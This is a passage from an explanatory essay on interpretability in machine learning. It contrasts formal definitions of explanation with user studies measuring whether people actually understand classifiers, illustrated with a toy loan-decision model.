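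Babic and Cohen instead propose using simple models, such as linear regressions and shallow trees, whose workings people can inspect. They accept that these models will sometimes be less accurate, including in medicine, but prefer that to relying on the "fool's gold" of explanations added later. Like Rudin's similar proposal, this works only if the people affected can follow the simple model.

### Which formal definitions confuse the two?

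A formal definition can be criticized for confusing explanation with understanding if it treats a fact about a program or an explanation as a fact about what people understand. Definitions vary widely in how far they do this.

| Definition | What it defines | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on leaves, rules or weights | a property of a program | they understand small programs |
| LIME's objective | a surrogate near one instance | they understand surrogates of low complexity |
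| Uniform interpretability | how well trees of limited depth can imitate a classifier | they understand trees of that depth |
| δ-interpretability | an improvement in a target model | the target model resembles them |
| Explanation game | scores for an explanation given to a user | they are perfectly rational |
| Inference equivariance | a match between a classifier and a user's mental models | somebody knows their mental models |
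| Sufficient and contrastive reasons | an explanation of one decision | none |
| c-interpretability | a ranking of classes of models | they understand what a computer can easily explain |
| SHAP scores | an explanation of one output | none |
| Causal abstraction | a relation between a program and an algorithm | none |

The definitions that make no assumption about people define only an explanation, or a relation that can serve as one. They are coherent, but people may misuse them. A researcher who proves that {x2, x3} is a sufficient reason has proved something about the lender's classifier, and would be wrong only to conclude from this that the applicant will understand the refusal.

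Minimality is a partial exception. Removing irrelevant features improves an explanation for any reader, but choosing the *smallest* sufficient reason assumes that readers do better with short explanations, which the definition doesn't establish. For the approval of (1,1,1), neither {x3} nor {x1, x2} contains an irrelevant feature, and this criterion selects {x3} only because it is shorter.

Definitions based on size depend entirely on the assumption that people can understand simple models. Lipton complained that many papers declare models interpretable without arguing for it. That criticism is not quite fair to Rudin, who offers some psychological evidence. It applies more clearly to a fixed limit on depth, which the three-pixel tree for recognising sevens can meet without explaining anything to a reader. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that the assumption persists because simplicity may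 be the only available proxy for understanding when the audience includes doctors, patients and the general public. A lender that knows its applicants could use a better proxy.

Ease of computation is an even weaker proxy for understanding, since lookup tables can rank above decision trees by that measure. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their ranking measures understanding, however. The theorem by Bressan and colleagues refers to readers only by implication, through the word *interpretable*.

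A definition that includes a person may not capture understanding either. Simulatability requires a person to work through every calculation, whereas de Regt requires them to see the important consequences without exact calculation. A clerk could correctly multiply 500 features by their weights and add the results without knowing whether more debt helps or hurts an application.

Inference equivariance comes closer, but an applicant who has merely memorised the lender's eight rows satisfies it. She probably understands the decisions by Fleisher's standard, since she can work out from the rows which changes would get her the loan, but she doesn't by Páez's, because she knows nothing about how the classifier works.

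## Testing whether people understand a classifier

A lender can check by calculation that high debt and no guarantor are a sufficient reason for refusing the applicant (1,0,0). To find out whether she understands the refusal, the lender has to test her. Researchers mostly use four kinds of test:

- *Forward simulation*: a person sees an input and predicts the output. For example, what would the lender decide about someone with low debt but no steady income and no guarantor?
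- *Counterfactual simulation*: a person sees an input and its output, and works out the effect of a change. Would the lender have approved the refused applicant if her debt had been low?
- *Error detection*: a person has to notice when an output is wrong.
- *Self-report*: a person rates their own understanding.

Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed both simulation tests, distinguish three levels of evaluation. *Application-grounded* evaluation gives real users their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people, and usually includes simulation tests. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation relies on a formal definition instead of experiments with people, as when a researcher reports that a new method produces smaller trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the third level is most appropriate once such experiments have validated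 the definition. For most formal definitions, researchers ran those experiments much later or not at all.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Limits on size are based on the assumption that people find small models easier to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of size matter. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same conditions recurred. For each variation, they ran one experiment about meals and one about medicines, with 150 people in each of the six experiments. The analysis covers only 367 of the 900 participants, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so it describes people who could already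 follow such rules.

New concepts slowed people most, by up to about 20 seconds per question. Greater length added about 10 seconds, and repeated conditions added a few seconds at most. Each new concept added about six seconds on average, and each extra line only about one. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. If this holds for loans, a lender that defines "in good order" as "steady income and low debt" may make its rule slower to use.

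These results support a penalty on size, such as Rudin's, when readers have little time. But they undermine measures that count only rules or leaves, because one unfamiliar concept can add as much time as six lines. None of the variations significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The aliens' concepts were also new to every participant, whereas Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. That earlier work fits Barbiero and colleagues' requirement that a model use concepts its user already has.

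### Do explanations improve predictions?

Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation gives away the answer, as a letter headed "reasons for refusal" does. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the outputs for new inputs.
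3. They studied the original 16 again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation and then with one. Thirty-two students gave 2,166 answers. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer instead of the model's output.

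LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, but by only one point on film reviews. Explanations that showed the most similar stored example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by nearly 10 points. Neither the other methods nor a combination of all the methods had a clear effect. The two larger gains had margins of error of about nine points, and about one in twenty such comparisons would be significant by chance alone. In the forward test, people might also have improved because they saw the 16 examples a second time. The experiment modestly supports using LIME's surrogates for tables of meaningful features, but not for text.

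Anchors, which are close to δ-sufficient reasons, raised accuracy by 5 points on the census data and 2 on the reviews, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Anchors can fail when the altered input no longer contains them. For example, the model judged one review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model judged it negative. The anchor didn't help because it applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet". Similarly, {x2, x3} guarantees a refusal as long as the applicant has high debt and no guarantor, but it doesn't settle what happens if she pays off the debt, whereas the contrastive reason {x2} does. A sufficient reason can therefore be correct without helping people predict how the model will treat an altered input, which is what a counterfactual test measures.

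### A transparent model whose mistakes people missed

Even people who can predict a model's output may not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two features or eight, and some in each group also saw the model's weights. On ordinary apartments, both models gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. The models predicted prices rather than classes, so the results apply to classifiers only by analogy.

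In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights came closest, which supports simulatability and limits on the number of non-zero weights. But those who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. Lipton's warning that linear models aren't automatically interpretable therefore applies even to quite small ones.

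The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same effect after scaling prices down to typical American levels. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms essentially removed it. The weights most likely drew people's attention away from the apartment.

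This result undermines one reason for wanting simulatability, though not simulatability as a definition. Babic and Cohen recommend simple models partly because people can inspect them, and here inspection made people worse at catching a mistake. However, the researchers chose the overpriced apartments by looking at the weights, so a transparent model can help someone searching for faults even if it distracts someone pricing an apartment.

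### Removing irrelevant details

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of minimal sufficient reasons. In it, 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from logical explanations. For example, a flower has a scent because it has spiky leaves, a head larger than its leaves, and a watery habitat. The explanation can omit spiky leaves if every flower in the set has them, and it can merge watery and muddy habitats into "water or mud" if both have the same effect.

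Irrelevance here depends on a set of cases, as in Halpern's account of explanation. One group received full explanations, and the others received explanations with details removed, details merged, or both. For each kind of organism, participants studied two explained examples and then classified six new ones without explanations.

Merging details made people more accurate, but removing them did not. People who received explanations with both changes answered faster than those who received full ones. The evidence is weak, because one group had only 15 members and the overall effect on accuracy barely reached significance. The results suggest that minimal explanations save readers time but don't necessarily help them learn the rule. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that their full explanations may already have been simple enough.

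The benefit of merging is a bigger problem for sufficient reasons, because they fix each feature at its exact value. If the lender recorded debt in ten brackets, a sufficient reason would include only the applicant's own bracket, but she might learn more from "any of the top three brackets".

### Counterfactuals with one value or a range

Contrastive reasons seem better suited to tests of prediction, because they describe what would change the output. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. As in the apartment experiments, participants estimated house prices with help from a model.

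Ranges helped people estimate a house's true price when they could see the model's prediction. Scores and single counterfactuals didn't help significantly more than no explanation, though the differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't significant either. People who had received ranges were also more willing to let the model decide, provided they could see all the house's details.

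Röber and colleagues count the better price estimates as better understanding of the model. That is doubtful, because a person can estimate a price more accurately just by staying closer to a good prediction from the model. They also ran a forward simulation test, in which people predicted the model's output for new houses without help. No group did significantly better than any other. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that explanations covering a range of inputs, such as conjunctive counterfactuals, help people make decisions, but no evidence that any of the explanations taught people how the model behaves.

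### Scores in front of fraud analysts

In an application-grounded test of SHAP-like scores, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in unknown features. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on real financial transactions and on public datasets, including one about credit.

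No version of the explanation made the decisions more accurate, but three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60% compared with no explanation. Participants rated one version highly for clarity and tended to call three others confusing. Standard measures of quality, such as whether removing the top-scoring features changes the model's output, did not predict which explanations people found clear.

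These findings undermine the assumption that scores satisfying Shapley's axioms will help people make decisions, though they don't contradict the axioms, which don't mention people. They also show that the choice of value function matters to users as well as to mathematicians. But Oliveira e Silva and colleagues scored the analysts' decisions about cases, not their predictions of the model's output, and an analyst could understand the model better without getting better at recognising fraud.

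### How much does a faithful explanation help?

Researchers usually assume that people will understand a model better if its explanations are more faithful to it. LIME's objective rewards fidelity for this reason. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people and a simulated AI whose exact rule the researchers knew. Each input was a wavy line. The AI put it in class A if one short stretch contained an added peak, and in class B if that stretch contained an added dip. The line had many natural peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch.

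For one group, the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only part of that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who named the right pattern |
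|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Heatmap correctness matters, since people's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when the heatmap was only 70% correct. But a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so a small gain in fidelity may make no difference to a reader. Even with perfect heatmaps, one cluster of people predicted very well and another stayed near chance. These results support requiring explanations to be faithful, but undermine using fidelity to measure understanding.

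The heatmaps resemble feature scores and have a similar main weakness. They showed people where to look but not what to look for, just as a large score for debt doesn't show how debt combines with income.

### Feeling that one understands

An easier method is to ask people whether they understand. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many statements that researchers have asked people to rate, such as "Explanations are easily understandable". Ratings like these can be badly misleading. Hase and Bansal asked participants whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In the experiment with wavy lines, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and in practice people can't tell when heatmaps are less correct.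 Baer and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people often feel they understand more than they can demonstrate.

The gap between perceived and actual understanding matters because explanations can increase trust just by making people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Nearly all of the rise in trust was statistically associated with the rise in perceived understanding, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including wrong ones. It also cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for understanding,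 trust and performance.

Low ratings of understanding are equally hard to interpret. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, found that participants reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. This is some evidence against the common view that contrastive explanations come naturally to people, but participants may have found the format unfamiliar and still been able to work out what an applicant would need to change.

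Objective tests can also fail to measure understanding. The healthcare review mentions an "error in understanding" score, which compares each feature's importance in the model with the importance a user thinks it has. An applicant who remembered her SHAP scores would get a perfect result, but she might not know whether paying off her debt would be enough to change the decision. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers that gave the same answers on five pictures, so the explanations were the only clue. The researchers selected pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so a person could pass by choosing the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible.

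### Understanding the parts of a vision model

Mechanistic explanations need a different test because they concern a network's internal variables. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people could understand internal features of six image networks. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the network, not an input such as income. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where. They then either clicked the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to respond, or described in words what it represented. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

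Earlier researchers asked people to choose which of two new pictures would activate a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated that test with example pictures that carried almost no information about the feature, and people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. As with tests of causal abstraction, raw scores are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline, so the new clicking task uses a scale on which 50 represents chance.

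On that scale, an ordinary network trained on labelled pictures scored 86, while four general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their measures of interpretability and performance on classifying pictures, dividing them into regions or grouping parts of objects. Their conclusion that there is no trade-off is too strong, because with only six networks a correlation has to be about 0.81 in either direction to reach significance. One of theirs was −0.77, which would be a considerable trade-off if it held for more networks.

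This experiment is therefore compatible with Barbiero and colleagues' claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, but gives it little support. The stronger finding is that people understood features better when the features responded to small, well-defined parts of a picture. This matters for causal abstraction, which can correctly match a variable in an algorithm to some pattern of activity even if nobody can recognise what the pattern responds to.

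Confidence was again misleading. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network that came last in the clicking test.

### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

Most of these experiments treat correct prediction as evidence of understanding. This is reasonable when the inputs are new, because a person who has only memorised old answers will fail on them. But an applicant who has memorised the lender's eight rows would pass both simulation tests, just as she satisfies inference equivariance.

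New inputs don't remove the problem entirely. Some people who accurately predicted the classes of the wavy lines still described the wrong pattern. They may have picked up the right pattern without being able to put it into words, or used a different one that often gave the same answers. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that are evidence of understanding but don't fully capture it. On that view, a researcher should test more than one.

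People can also understand a mechanism that they cannot run in their heads. Everyone who saw the eight-feature price model with its weights had a complete and correct description of it. Many could probably have explained that the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, but they estimated the total poorly. A calculator would have made their estimates much better without teaching them anything about the model. In such cases, a test of simulatability measures skill at arithmetic as well as understanding. An experimenter can reduce this problem by providing a calculator, or by asking only whether the price would rise or fall.

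Neither simulation test can show whether someone understands a program's internal logic. The engineer who believes the lender runs circuit A when it runs circuit B will correctly predict every decision and every effect of changing an application. To expose her mistake, a researcher has to ask her about a change to the program, such as whether the lender would still approve applicant (1,0,1) if someone cut the connection from the guarantor to the income check.
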